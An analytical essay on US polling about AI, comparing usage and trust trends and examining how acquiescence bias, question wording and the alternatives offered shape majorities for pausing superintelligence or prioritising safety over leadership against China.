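Quinnipiac University surveyed 1,397 adults in March 2026, repeating many of its questions from April 2025. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 51% had used AI tools to research topics they were curious about, up from 37%. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives also rose, from 44% to 55%. Trust in AI-generated information barely changed, with 22% in 2025 and 21% in 2026 saying they could trust it most or almost all of the time (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026, trend tables).

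Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), based on a June survey of 3,152 adults, reports that use and self-rated knowledge of AI increased significantly while trust remained "low and largely unchanged". In the previous year's survey, 31% of adults trusted AI somewhat or fully to make fair and unbiased decisions. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a study with Bentley University, found that the share of people who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year, close to the 40% Gallup recorded in 2023.

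Estimates of how many people use AI vary because pollsters count different things. YouGov (2026) found in February that 63% of Americans had used AI but only 23% used it regularly. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, counted people who had used a large language model in the past week, while AP-NORC (2026) counted daily chatbot users. Changes over time within one survey are therefore more informative than differences between surveys.

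| Survey | Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Have never used AI tools | 33% (April 2025) | 27% (March 2026) |
| Pew Research Center | Use AI chatbots | 33% (2024) | 49% (February 2026) |
| Rainie and Anderson | Used a large language model in the past week | 52% (early 2025) | 65% (May 2026) |
| AP-NORC | Use AI chatbots daily | 6% (2024) | 11% (2026) |
| Gallup, with SCSP | Call themselves somewhat or very knowledgeable about AI | 60% (2025) | 68% (June 2026) |
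| Gallup, with Bentley | Trust businesses some or a lot to use AI responsibly | 31% (2025) | 27% (2026) |

Pew changed its question between the two years, so part of its 16-point rise may come from the wording.

In the Quinnipiac poll, 51% of adults use AI for research but only 21% trust it most of the time, so at least 30% use it for research without trusting it that much. Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, called this contradiction "striking". But people can use a tool they do not fully trust if they choose the tasks carefully. WTOP's *How US adults are using AI, according to AP-NORC polling* (2025) describes an audiologist in Iowa who plans meals with ChatGPT but avoids it for medical advice, because she has seen chatbots invent facts about subjects she studied for years.

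### Private benefits and shared risks

A chatbot helps its user immediately, while any danger from developing more powerful AI falls on everyone and barely changes when one person stops using chatbots. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 million people each get $300 of value a year from a chatbot, and that their combined use funds research that exposes each of them to an expected loss of $500 a year (the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability). Suppose too that the risk falls in proportion to the number of people who quit.

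One person who quits using the chatbot gives up $300 and reduces their expected loss by $500 ÷ 100,000,000, or $0.000005. A law that ended both the research and the chatbots would cost that person $300 but save them $500, so they have good reason to keep using the chatbot and to vote for the law. A pause that stopped only the research and left existing chatbots running would be even better for them, because they would avoid the $500 loss and keep the $300 benefit.

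In general, if *n* people each get a benefit *b* and each face an expected loss *h*, someone who considers only their own interests does both whenever

*h* ÷ *n* < *b* < *h*

Someone who thought the expected loss was only $100 would also use the chatbot but would oppose a law that took it away. Since both people use the chatbot, their use can't show which of them wants the law.

The example depends on people giving little weight to strangers. One person's use costs the 100 million people a total of $500, so someone who cared about every stranger as much as themselves would quit. They might still continue if they expected other customers or investors to replace the lost revenue.

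Surveys offer some support for this explanation. In Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey, 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said they hurt it. About half of adults use chatbots, so roughly six in ten users must see a benefit. Forty percent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, but 31% expected one on themselves. In the Quinnipiac poll, 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, while 30% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete.

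In the Quinnipiac poll, 55% of respondents expect AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives. At least 24% of adults must both expect this and have used AI, so many users do not believe that AI benefits them personally and harms only society. They may find their own chatbot useful but expect to suffer from other people's use of AI, such as an employer's decision to replace staff.

### Use that people did not choose

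Some people use AI because an employer or a software company has added it to the tools they already use. WTOP notes that Google automatically places AI-generated answers at the top of search results. People who read those answers because they appear first have hardly made a decision about AI. In Pew's survey, 60% of adults said they read such summaries, more than the 49% who use chatbots, and another 10% were not sure whether they had.

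People who use AI at work may not have chosen to. In the summer 2026 survey led by Rutgers researchers, 44% of employed adults used AI for work and 31% said their job required it. If nearly all of those with this requirement do use AI, about seven in ten people who use it at work are required to. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) links growing use at work to employers introducing AI tools, with daily use rising from 15% to 23% between April and November 2025.

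However, requirements at work can't account for most of the growth. In the Rutgers survey, 68% of adults used AI for personal purposes, up from 45% in late 2024. Many of these people freely chose to use a chatbot, but a pause on superintelligence would not take away the chatbots that already exist.

### Whether users want different rules

AI users might still be a separate group from the people who want limits on AI. In the FLI poll, 42% of those who favoured going ahead with superhuman AI used AI tools daily, as did 40% of those who favoured going ahead with expert-level AI. Bryson Gillette also reports that 27% of people who opposed building superhuman AI for now had never used AI tools, and that the figure was 30% for expert-level AI.

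Even so, most people who used AI daily probably did not favour going ahead with superhuman AI. Only 16% of adults favoured going ahead, and 42% of them used AI daily, which is about 7% of all adults. They could be a majority of daily users only if fewer than about 13% of adults used AI daily, and Pew found 24% using chatbots daily a few months later. Of the 64% of adults who opposed building superhuman AI for now, about 73% had used AI tools. That is roughly 47% of all adults.

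Policy preferences did vary with AI use. The three most popular approaches among daily users were regulating advanced AI like software, regulating it like pharmaceuticals, and developing it slowly under heavy regulation. An immediate pause ranked second among people who had never used AI or had used it only once or twice, but was not in the top three among daily users. Thirty-nine percent of daily users supported unrestricted development, one of the highest shares of any group. Some of them probably supported regulation too, since the question allowed several answers.

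Using AI often is also different from knowing about it. In the FLI poll, people with high knowledge scores were the most cautious but used AI about as much as people with moderate scores. People with low scores were more likely never to have used it. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of AI, compared with 59% of all adults. But when asked to judge 12 statements about AI, daily users got 49% right and adults overall got 48%. A poll that finds "people familiar with AI" more relaxed about it may therefore be measuring confidence rather than knowledge.

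The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares AI use with views on regulation more directly. In June and July 2026, the centre asked 1,320 adults both how often they had used AI in the past month and whether the government had done too little to regulate it.

| AI use in the past month | Government has done too little to regulate AI | AI's effect on the US over 10 years will be negative |
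|---|---|---|
| Never | 71% | 54% |
| Once or twice, or a few times | 70% | 40% |
| Many times or almost every day | 63% | 29% |

Heavy users are much more optimistic than non-users about AI's effects, but most of them still want more regulation. The gap between the two groups is 25 points on AI's effects but only eight on regulation. The eight-point gap could be chance, because the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about nine points, using the centre's figure for the uncertainty that weighting adds. Only 6% of heavy users said the government had regulated too much, compared with 13% of non-users.

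Gallup's 2025 figures show a similar pattern. Vigers and Lall report that 46% of AI users trusted AI somewhat or fully, compared with 31% of all adults. But trust made little difference to support for safety rules. Of the 80% of adults who wanted to keep such rules, 30% trusted AI, or 24% of all adults. This means about 77% of adults who trusted AI wanted to keep the rules, close to the 80% among adults overall.

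Daily users differ from adults overall in whom they trust to regulate AI. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that 44% of daily users would trust an AI company's chief executive over their member of Congress, while 34% would trust the member of Congress. Among all adults, 26% chose the executive and 34% chose the member of Congress. Chatbot users and non-users differ less in their views of the AI race with China. Pew Research Center found that 16% of users and 9% of non-users thought the United States was ahead, while 36% of each group thought China was.

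### Whether use changes opinions

A difference in opinion between users and non-users doesn't show that using AI changes what people think. People who already like the technology may be quicker to adopt it, and people who fear it may stay away. For example, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) found that people who used generative AI more were more opposed to banning future AI capable of subjective experience, such as feelings. The correlation would look the same whether the use or the opinion came first.

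Age also complicates the comparison between chatbot users and non-users. Search Engine Journal's *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* reports Pew's finding that 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those 65 and over. Adults under 30 were also the most likely to expect AI to harm society. A simple comparison could therefore understate how much more positive users are than non-users of the same age.

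Trends over time are weak evidence that using AI does not make people much more favourable to it. As use grew in the Quinnipiac polls, the share who said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%. Semafor's *American Gen Zers are growing more uneasy about AI* (2026) reports that regular use among Generation Z rose from 47% to 51% in a year, while hope and excitement fell steeply. Use might still have made some people more favourable while news about AI or fears about jobs pushed opinion the other way.

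Surveys that reinterview the same people can better separate these possibilities. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same 1,241 people in February–March and June–July 2026. The share using AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16%, although other polls found a rise. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% to 68%, a change within the margin of error. The published results do not compare people who changed how often they used AI with people who did not. Even that comparison would leave some doubt, because people who grow more worried about AI may use it less.

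Researchers could test whether using a chatbot changes support for a pause by giving one to a random half of a group of non-users for several months and then surveying the whole group. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) describes a related experiment, in which researchers randomly assigned people to online discussions with different AI tools and asked them before and afterwards whether AI "should be regulated to prevent misuse". An enthusiastic user could agree with that and still oppose a pause, so the question is a poor test of support for one.

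*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) reports another experiment, which changed what people knew about AI rather than how much they used it. People who received information about deceptive uses of AI in elections were more likely to support completely stopping AI development and use. Views on limits can evidently change without any change in use, but the experiment can't show how using a chatbot affects those views.

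### Buying a product and choosing a rule

A sceptic could reply that behaviour is a more reliable guide to people's views than survey answers. People give up nothing by telling a pollster that nobody should build superintelligence, but they lose something useful if they stop using a chatbot. Economists call the preferences people show through their choices "revealed preferences", and often trust them more than stated ones. On this view, someone who calls for a halt but opens ChatGPT every morning does not really mean it.

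People's choices reveal their preferences only among the options they have. Someone deciding whether to use a chatbot controls only their own use, while everyone else carries on as before, but a voter deciding on a pause chooses whether every company may build superintelligence or none may. Similarly, a driver can support a lower speed limit and still keep up with traffic until the law changes.

The sceptic has a stronger case about how much people care. Someone who felt sure that an AI company was endangering their family might refuse its products even if refusing achieved nothing, as some people boycott companies they consider immoral. Continued use suggests that many supporters of a pause do not feel that strongly, or do not connect the chatbot with the danger. A better test of their commitment would be whether they still wanted a pause if it made their own chatbot worse or more expensive.

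## Agree-style questions and the alternatives offered

Many of the majorities for a pause come from agree-style questions, which can enlarge a majority in two ways. Some respondents agree with whatever they read, even if they don't support the policy. Others do support it, but only because the question omits an alternative they would prefer.

### Respondents who agree with anything

Researchers use split-ballot experiments to detect acquiescence, or yes-saying, because an automatic "agree" looks the same as a sincere one in a single question. They randomly assign half the sample to a statement and the other half to its reverse. If everyone answered from conviction, the share who agree with the statement would match the share who disagree with the reverse. Yes-saying raises agreement with both versions, so the first share exceeds the second.

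In 1981, the American researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser set out three explanations for why people tend to agree with survey statements. The tendency may be part of someone's personality. Respondents may defer to a researcher whom they see as having higher status. Or they may fall back on "agree" when they don't know how to answer.

The psychologist Jon Krosnick explained yes-saying as a way to save effort. To answer carefully, people have to work out what a question means, recall what they know and weigh it up. Someone who wants to finish quickly may think of one reason to agree and stop without looking for reasons to disagree. Questions about superintelligence could be especially prone to yes-saying, since many respondents probably have no ready-made opinion.

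The effect can be large. In December 2020, Seth Hill and Molly Roberts showed Americans a series of claims, some true and some false, about the 2016 presidential election. For example, some respondents read that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump, while others read that he had not. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) reanalysed the data in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* and found that belief in a claim was on average 14.7 percentage points higher when respondents expressed it by answering "true" than when they expressed it by answering "false" to the opposite claim.

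The problem is not limited to questions of fact like those. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* discusses agree-disagree measures of populism, racism and sexism, and notes that the format can inflate the share of people who endorse a statement and that political scientists often overlook this.

### How much yes-saying a majority can hide

A simple model shows how yes-saying affects a poll result. Suppose a share *y* of respondents agree with everything, and a share *t* of the rest truly favour a statement. The share who agree with the statement is then

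*A* = *y* + (1 − *y*)*t*

The yes-sayers would also agree with the reverse of the statement, together with everyone else who truly opposes the original:

*R* = *y* + (1 − *y*)(1 − *t*)

Adding the two equations gives *A* + *R* = 1 + *y*, so

*y* = *A* + *R* − 1

Without yes-saying, the two shares would add up to 100%. Yes-sayers count towards both, so any excess over 100% equals the proportion of yes-sayers in the sample.

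Suppose 64% of respondents in one half of a sample agree that companies should pause, and 46% in the other half agree that companies should not. These shares add up to 110%, so *y*, the share of yes-sayers, is 10%. Yes-sayers account for 10 of the 64 points, and the other 54 come from the remaining 90% of respondents. Support among people who answer from conviction is therefore 54 ÷ 90, or 60%, so yes-saying raised the result by four points but did not create the majority.

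If opinion were evenly split, a much larger share of respondents would have to agree with any statement to produce a 64% result. With *t* at 50%, *y* + (1 − *y*) ÷ 2 = 64%, so *y*, the share who would agree with anything, would have to be 28%. In that case, 64% would also agree that companies should not pause.

### Careless answers in opt-in panels

The share of respondents who say yes to everything seems to depend heavily on where a pollster recruits them. Hill and Roberts used Lucid, an online survey platform, and an oddity in their data led other researchers to test whether the source of respondents mattered.

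In earlier experiments, including Schuman and Presser's, yes-saying was least common among the best-educated people. The 2020 data appeared to show the same pattern, but the survey company had coded 14 respondents' missing education entries as −3105, which distorted the calculation. Hill and Roberts (2025) published a correction. With those 14 respondents removed, yes-saying was most common among people who reported a postgraduate degree.

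In August 2025, Cruz and colleagues repeated the experiment and added new questions. They surveyed 2,193 people through Cint and 3,036 through Bovitz–Forthright, a panel known for better answers. On Bovitz, they could check the education people reported against the company's records. Yes-saying averaged 11.7 points on Cint and 4.9 on Bovitz. The strange link with education appeared again on Cint but not on Bovitz.

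They concluded that inattentive and dishonest respondents had created the link. Someone who clicks through a survey without reading it may claim a postgraduate degree and answer "true" to everything. Such degrees are uncommon, so a few false claims can distort the results for that group.

Attention checks, which test whether respondents have read a short text, only partly solve the problem. About 41% of the Cint respondents passed every check, compared with 66% of those from Bovitz. Among Cint respondents who passed them all, those who reported more education were still somewhat more prone to yes-saying.

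These results apply directly to the AI Policy Institute's poll, because the institute recruits respondents through Cint's opt-in panels. It gives less weight to those who fail attention checks, which probably reduces careless answering but doesn't eliminate it. FLI's poll is harder to judge because its pollster did not name the panel.

### Yes-saying on both sides of the puzzle

FLI's 64% support for an "immediate pause" came from a list that let respondents back several approaches, a format in which some people may agree with whatever they are offered. Since 73% of respondents backed slow, heavily regulated development, at least 37% must have supported both.

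Developers can't keep working slowly and stop work at the same time. Some of the 37% may have meant that either approach would be acceptable, or that a pause should come first, followed by slow development. Others may have supported every cautious-sounding item without comparing them.

The answers of people who work in AI or machine learning are more suspicious. Bryson Gillette found that 52% of them supported unrestricted development, although heavy regulation was their most supported approach. At least 4% must therefore have supported both, and the minimum would be 25% if this group backed heavy regulation as often as the public did. Some of those who supported both may be real AI workers with mixed feelings about their industry. But a job in AI is also rare, like a postgraduate degree, so a few careless respondents who wrongly claimed to have one could distort the group's results.

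Respondents who knew little about current AI gave similarly contradictory answers. The two approaches they supported most were heavy regulation and an immediate pause, yet 39% also supported unrestricted development. When Bryson Gillette made them choose one position on superhuman AI, only 23% wanted to go ahead under normal business processes or faster. So at least 16% of this group supported unrestricted development in the list of approaches but didn't choose to go ahead with superhuman AI. Some may have excluded superhuman AI from their support, since the list also covered expert-level systems, but only 21% wanted to go ahead with those.

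Yes-saying can't inflate FLI's other 64% figure, for superhuman AI, in the same way, because respondents had to choose one position and no option meant "yes". People who want to save effort can still pick the first option that seems acceptable, but that doesn't necessarily favour caution.

The choice questions also provide a rough check on the list. Opposition in those questions was 57% for expert-level AI and 64% for superhuman AI, and the list covered both. If true support for pausing advanced AI is between 57% and 64%, the model implies yes-saying of between zero and about 16%. This estimate is rough because someone can want proof of safety before a system is built without wanting an immediate halt.

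Questions about national leadership also encourage agreement. Asking how important it is for the United States to lead suggests that leading has some importance. "Somewhat important" is an easy answer for someone with no opinion, and three of Pew's five answer options rated leadership at least somewhat important. Pew reduced this pressure by adding "if at all" to its question. RAND used a numerical scale with no statement to agree with, and its 72% was close to Gallup's 79% and Pew's 77%, which suggests that wording alone did not create those majorities.

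The table applies the model to results on both sides. The third column shows how much yes-saying there would have to be for true support to fall short of a majority. The last two columns show estimated true support among people who don't agree automatically, using the rates from the better and the worse panel in Cruz and colleagues' experiment.

| View | Poll result | Yes-saying needed to hide the lack of a majority | True support if 5% always say yes | True support if 12% always say yes |
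|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not build smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control (AI Policy Institute) | 82% | 64% | 81% | 80% |
| Important for the US to have more advanced AI (Vigers and Lall) | 79% | 58% | 78% | 76% |
| US leadership at least somewhat important (Pew Research Center) | 77% | 54% | 76% | 74% |
| Immediate pause on advanced AI (Bryson Gillette) | 64% | 28% | 62% | 59% |
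| Competition is a good reason to build superhuman AI (Bryson Gillette) | 59% | 18% | 57% | 53% |

Adjusting for yes-saying at these rates would leave every majority intact, though the least secure is the one that called competition a good reason to build superhuman AI. But the rates come from claims about election campaigns, some of them years old, and people may say yes more or less often to proposals about AI. None of the polls discussed here tested a pause against its reverse, so their own rates of yes-saying are unknown.

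Yes-saying has a larger effect on the number of people who seem to hold both views, because someone who agrees with everything will agree with both. FLI's 64% against building superhuman AI for now and the 59% who called competition a good reason to build it overlap by at least 23%. If 12% of the sample called competition a good reason only because they say yes to everything, 47% did so sincerely, and the minimum who sincerely held both views would be 11% (47% + 64% − 100%). Each percentage point of yes-saying lowers this minimum by one point.

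### What happens when a question mentions the other side

Pollsters can make an agree-style item more balanced by telling respondents that some people oppose the proposal. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, did this in an April 2023 poll of 2,444 US adults about pausing certain kinds of AI research, shortly after technology leaders had called for such a pause in an open letter.

YouGov had already asked about the pause in three wordings and found 58–61% support and 19–23% opposition. One version said that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Rethink Priorities said only that "some" had, and briefly explained why other technology leaders disagreed. It found 51% support and 25% opposition, with 20% neutral.

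Rethink Priorities suggested that its more neutral wording may explain the lower support. That is possible, but YouGov also mentioned the opposing view in one version of its question and still found 60% in favour. Polls can differ by this much even when the wording is nearly the same. Rethink Priorities found that 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, while Monmouth University had asked a very similar question three months earlier and found 55%.

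A question that mentions opponents still gives people only one proposal to accept or reject. They may support a pause because they want something done about AI and the question offers no other option.

### One ban, two alternatives

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll shows how much the alternative offered can affect support for a policy. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, with a reported margin of error of 4.2 points, and asked them to choose between three policies, two at a time.

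- **No regulation** would put no requirements on AI systems. Responsibility for illegal activity would "fall on users of AI models".
- **A ban** would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI "more powerful than those currently in existence". Companies could build such systems only after further research had proved them safe.
- **Guardrails** would require safety measures and security standards for companies' most advanced models. These would have to prevent people from using AI to create bioweapons and prevent AI from "evading human control".

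The institute asked a similar set of questions about building data centres, which house the computers that run AI, in the respondent's own community.

| Choice | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | Guardrails, 78% | No regulation, 8% |
| Ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | Ban, 63% | No regulation, 17% |
| Guardrails or ban on more powerful AI | Guardrails, 66% | Ban, 21% |
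| Local data centres with AI guardrails or with no AI-specific rules | With guardrails, 73% | No AI-specific rules, 6% |
| No local data centres or data centres with no AI-specific rules | No data centres, 57% | No AI-specific rules, 21% |
| Local data centres with AI guardrails or none at all | With guardrails, 47% | None at all, 38% |

Support for the AI ban fell from 63% when the alternative was no regulation to 21% when the alternative was guardrails, although the description of the ban was almost identical both times. About two-thirds of the voters who would choose the ban over no regulation would therefore not choose it over guardrails. The institute gave some questions to only part of the sample, so different voters may have answered the two versions. If the institute divided the voters at random, this would add some uncertainty but could hardly explain a 42-point fall.

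Support for the ban fell in both parties, from 73% to 26% among Democrats and from 56% to 18% among Republicans. Support for a ban on local data centres fell less, by 19 points. People may object to a data centre for reasons that AI guardrails don't address, such as its effect on their neighbourhood.

The AI Policy Institute concludes that voters who chose the AI ban were mainly rejecting a lack of regulation, not calling for prohibition. The results support this, since most voters preferred guardrails when offered them. The results also rank the options consistently, with guardrails first, the ban second and no regulation last, which random answers would be unlikely to produce.

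The three choices between AI policies do not mention a drawback of either the ban or the guardrails, although the institute says that these central questions gave the argument against regulation along with the proposal. Its other questions often do give it. Here, voters did not read that a ban might delay new medicines, or that guardrails might slow American companies. The guardrails option also named two frightening dangers and promised to prevent them, and the ban might have won more support if it had promised the same.

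### A pause on superintelligence and guardrails for everything else

The institute's "ban" is a pause that covers far more than superintelligence. It would prevent any company from building even a slightly better version of today's most powerful model. Someone could oppose this policy and still want a halt before AI becomes more intelligent than humans.

Many of the institute's respondents seem to have held this view. In the same poll, 82% wanted companies to hold back from smarter-than-human AI "until they can demonstrate they can control them", and only 8% disagreed. If the same voters answered both questions, at least 48% wanted companies to hold back in this way and also preferred guardrails to the ban.

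These two answers are compatible, because guardrails could apply to the next generation of models while companies waited for proof of control before building anything smarter than a human. The low support for the ban suggests that a pause becomes much less popular when it covers all progress in AI and people have a milder option that promises safety. It doesn't mean that only 21% support a pause on superintelligence.

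The 82% figure also has a weakness, because anyone who disagreed had to accept companies building machines smarter than humans without being able to control them, which few people would want to defend. The institute placed this statement between two others that were just as hard to reject. Eighty-four percent agreed that losing control of AI is a serious risk and that Congress should ensure someone deals with it, and 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch".

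The statement about Congress combines a claim about risk with a demand for action, so people who accept only one of them cannot answer accurately. The off-switch statement does not explain what a switch would be. The institute's report describes several possibilities, including controls on the chips that AI needs, withdrawing access to a model and cutting the power to a data centre, but a voter may have pictured something as simple as unplugging a machine.

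All three statements also favour control, so anyone who agreed automatically would look like a firm supporter of safety. An opposing statement, such as "Companies should build smarter-than-human AI as soon as they can", would have helped identify them.

### Strategic advantage and company freedom

Support for competing with other countries also depends on the alternative offered. When the AI Policy Institute asked respondents to choose between strategic advantage and giving developers "the freedom to innovate and bring benefits of AI to the public", they chose strategic advantage by 71% to 17%.

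Another question began with the argument that government should help American companies "innovate quickly and stay ahead of foreign competitors". It then mentioned officials who worry about national security risks from unreviewed models. 69% of respondents wanted the government to check advanced models for serious risks before their release, while 19% wanted it to avoid new review requirements and help companies develop AI quickly.

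The option that invoked rivalry with other countries therefore won in one question and lost in the other. Voters' support for leaving companies free to move fast was more consistent, at 17% in one question and 19% in the other. National security also helped the winning option both times, first as protection from enemies and then as protection from dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons.

If the same voters answered both questions, at least 40% of them chose strategic advantage over developers' freedom and also chose safety review over speed. A government could pursue both strategic advantage and safety review.

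The 71% is a poor measure of how many people want national leadership. The option combined keeping AI from enemies with maintaining an advantage, so voters who cared about only one would still choose it. Slightly more Democrats (77%) than Republicans (74%) chose it, although Pew found Republicans much more likely to consider American leadership very important. Many Democrats may have chosen it to keep AI from enemies, or to reject freedom for developers, without caring much about leading.

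### Why the gaps do not measure yes-saying

The difference between 82% agreement with holding back smarter-than-human AI and 21% support for the ban can't mean that most people agree automatically. In the model, if true support were 21% and yes-saying raised it to 82%, *y* would be (82% − 21%) ÷ (100% − 21%), or about 77%.

Of the proposals that the institute asked voters to support or oppose, government safety testing of AI models got 59% support, export restrictions got 64% and a formal safety review got 65%. If 77% of voters agreed with everything they were asked, every proposal would have got at least 77%.

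The two questions differ in too many other ways, any of which could change a sincere person's answer. One was a statement of principle for companies about AI smarter than humans, and people who disliked it could only disagree or say they were not sure. The other was a proposal to make companies' work on anything more powerful than today's systems illegal, and voters who did not want that ban could choose guardrails instead.

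The format of the institute's questions also has no consistent effect. The institute measured support for federal oversight of AI in eight ways, and wrote in its summary of the poll that the size of the majority depends on the question. In the five questions that asked voters to choose between two approaches, 62–78% chose oversight. In the three that asked whether they supported or opposed a single proposal, 59–71% supported it. If yes-saying were the main influence, the single proposals should have received more support, though those questions covered different policies and also gave arguments for and against.

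The institute has a stake in these answers. PC Gamer reported in 2023 that the institute said it believes "proactive government regulation can significantly reduce the destabilizing effects from AI". It designed and ran the June 2026 poll itself, but it also published the full wording, so others can notice a missing counterargument.

The AI Policy Institute defends its methods by citing a 2023 check in which it paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions with the same wording. The results were close, which is some evidence that the institute's panels give similar answers to another pollster's. But the check could not detect any effect of the wording, because that effect would have appeared in both polls.

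To measure yes-saying, a pollster would have to keep the proposal the same and reverse only the statement. Half of the voters could be asked whether they agree that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they show they can control it, and the other half whether they agree that companies should be free to build it before then. Since 8% disagreed with the original statement, about 8% should agree with the reverse if nobody says yes automatically. If 12% of voters say yes automatically, about 20% should agree with the reverse.

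To test the effect of alternatives, a different experiment would keep the statement the same and randomly vary the alternative to a pause on smarter-than-human AI, such as no regulation or guardrails that let companies continue. Voters should also be able to choose both guardrails for AI in general and a pause on anything smarter than humans, since many may want both.

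## What people choose when safety and leadership conflict

To show whether people would give up safety or national leadership, a poll has to make them trade one for the other, rather than ask about each separately. Several pollsters have asked such questions since 2023, and more people usually choose safety, often by a wide margin. But in some of the polls that stress how caution could let China lead, the result is close or more people choose leadership.

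### Why separate questions cannot show priorities

Suppose one person privately rates safety rules at 8 and American leadership at 3, while another rates the rules at 3 and leadership at 8. If a pollster asks whether each goal is important, both people will say yes to both. Their answers don't show which goal each person would put first, because that depends on the difference between the two ratings. Rating scales such as RAND's measure how much people care, but respondents can still give every goal the top score.

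A question that attaches a cost makes people compare the two goals. Their answers then also depend on how likely the cost seems. If someone values safety rules at *S* and the national lead at *L*, and believes the rules would end the lead with probability *p*, they should prefer the rules whenever

*S* > *p* × *L*

Someone who values the safety rules at 4 and the lead at 10 would choose the rules if the chance of losing the lead were below 40%, and the lead if that chance were higher. The same person could therefore choose safety when told that the country "might" lose its lead under the rules, and leadership when told that it "would".

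### Careful development against speed

The clearest preference for caution over leadership comes from a poll of 1,001 registered voters on 12–15 December 2025. A Democratic and a Republican polling firm ran it jointly for Fox News, drawing the sample at random from a national voter file. Asked what the top priority for US policy on AI development should be, 80% chose "careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States", while 19% chose "rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations" (Fox News, 2025). A majority of every group that Fox News describes favoured caution.

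Voters had to rank the two goals in the Fox question, which they don't have to do when asked about each one separately. But neither option included the United States losing its lead as a result of careful development. A voter who thinks careful companies build better products could have chosen caution and still expected America to stay ahead.

Only 1% of the Fox sample gave no preference, so some voters without a firm view probably chose whichever option sounded more sensible. In a similar poll discussed below, 23% said they were not sure. Even if the same share of Fox's voters had been unsure and all of them had chosen caution, voters who did have a view and chose caution would still make up 57% of the sample.

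In the Axios Harris poll of May 2025, 77% wanted companies to create AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, according to Axios' *Americans to business* (2025). The other 23% wanted companies to develop AI quickly, even if that meant mistakes along the way. The sample was 2,123 adults, according to AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025). Support for going slowly ranged from 63% among millennials to 91% among baby boomers. Since the question was about companies and breakthroughs, not other countries, the result shows that people will wait for better technology but not that they would let another country have it first.

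The AI Policy Institute's June 2024 poll came closer to testing the conflict between safety and leadership. In it, 75% of each party preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be first. The institute surveyed 1,040 people, with a margin of error of 3.4 points, according to TIME. As in the Fox poll, the careful option did not include another country getting there first.

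### How "careful" tilts a question

The words "careful" and "as fast as possible" favour caution, because few people want to defend carelessness. They also set a moderate position against an extreme one. If respondents placed "careful" development at 4 on a scale of speed from 0 (a complete halt) to 10 (as fast as possible), the midpoint between the two options would be 7, and anyone whose ideal speed was below 7 would be closer to "careful". Someone who wanted a speed of 6 would therefore choose "careful" even though they would like AI to develop faster than the option implies.

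If the alternative were "somewhat faster" development, at 6, this person would switch because the midpoint would fall to 5. If people's ideal speeds were spread evenly along the scale, 70% would choose "careful" over "as fast as possible", but only 50% would choose it over "somewhat faster". A large majority for caution could therefore include many people who want fairly quick progress.

Groups that worry about losing to China have used this kind of wording too. In May 2024, the polling firm McLaughlin & Associates and Gingrich360, former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich's company, surveyed 2,000 registered voters online for America's New Majority Project. They asked whether policy should let Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible" or "put limits on its development". The project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024) reports that 66% chose limits and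 19% chose speed.

### Questions that mention losing the lead

In April 2026 the polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to weigh stricter AI regulation against the American lead in AI. Swartz (2026), the company's head of product, reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority preferred stricter rules even when the question presented them as "potentially ceding" the lead to China. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters, but more of them still wanted it than opposed it. Swartz's text doesn't give the overall percentage, so readers can't tell from it whether the majority was narrow or large.

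In March 2025, an earlier Change Research survey asked 2,299 registered voters about each goal separately and then about the choice between them. A majority wanted to maintain America's lead in AI and slow China's development. A majority also preferred stricter rules at home even if they made American companies less competitive globally. Swartz concludes that voters hold both priorities but choose safety when they have to pick one. That fairly describes the electorate as a whole, but it may describe fewer individual voters than it seems to, because two bare majorities may barely overlap.

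In September 2023, the AI Policy Institute polled people on preventing superintelligence and on the argument that it is "better us than China" who builds the most powerful AI. Vox reports that a majority rejected the argument in each of five questions. Vox gives figures for only one of these questions, in which 67% said AI models' power should be restricted even though this risked American companies falling behind China, and 14% disagreed.

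Five questions answered by the same people in one survey aren't five independent tests, because whatever shaped one answer probably shaped the others. The institute also campaigns for regulation, which may have influenced what it asked.

Daniel Colson, the institute's executive director, said in AIPI's press release *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* that voters were not concerned about the United States falling behind China. His own poll makes this doubtful. Seventy-three percent wanted to restrict Chinese companies' access to American cloud computing, which supplies the processing power for building AI, and 67% wanted to limit how powerful AI models can become. If the same voters answered both questions, at least 40% must have wanted both policies (73% + 67% − 100%). Many voters may have cared about China's progress and still thought that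 limits at home were worth the risk.

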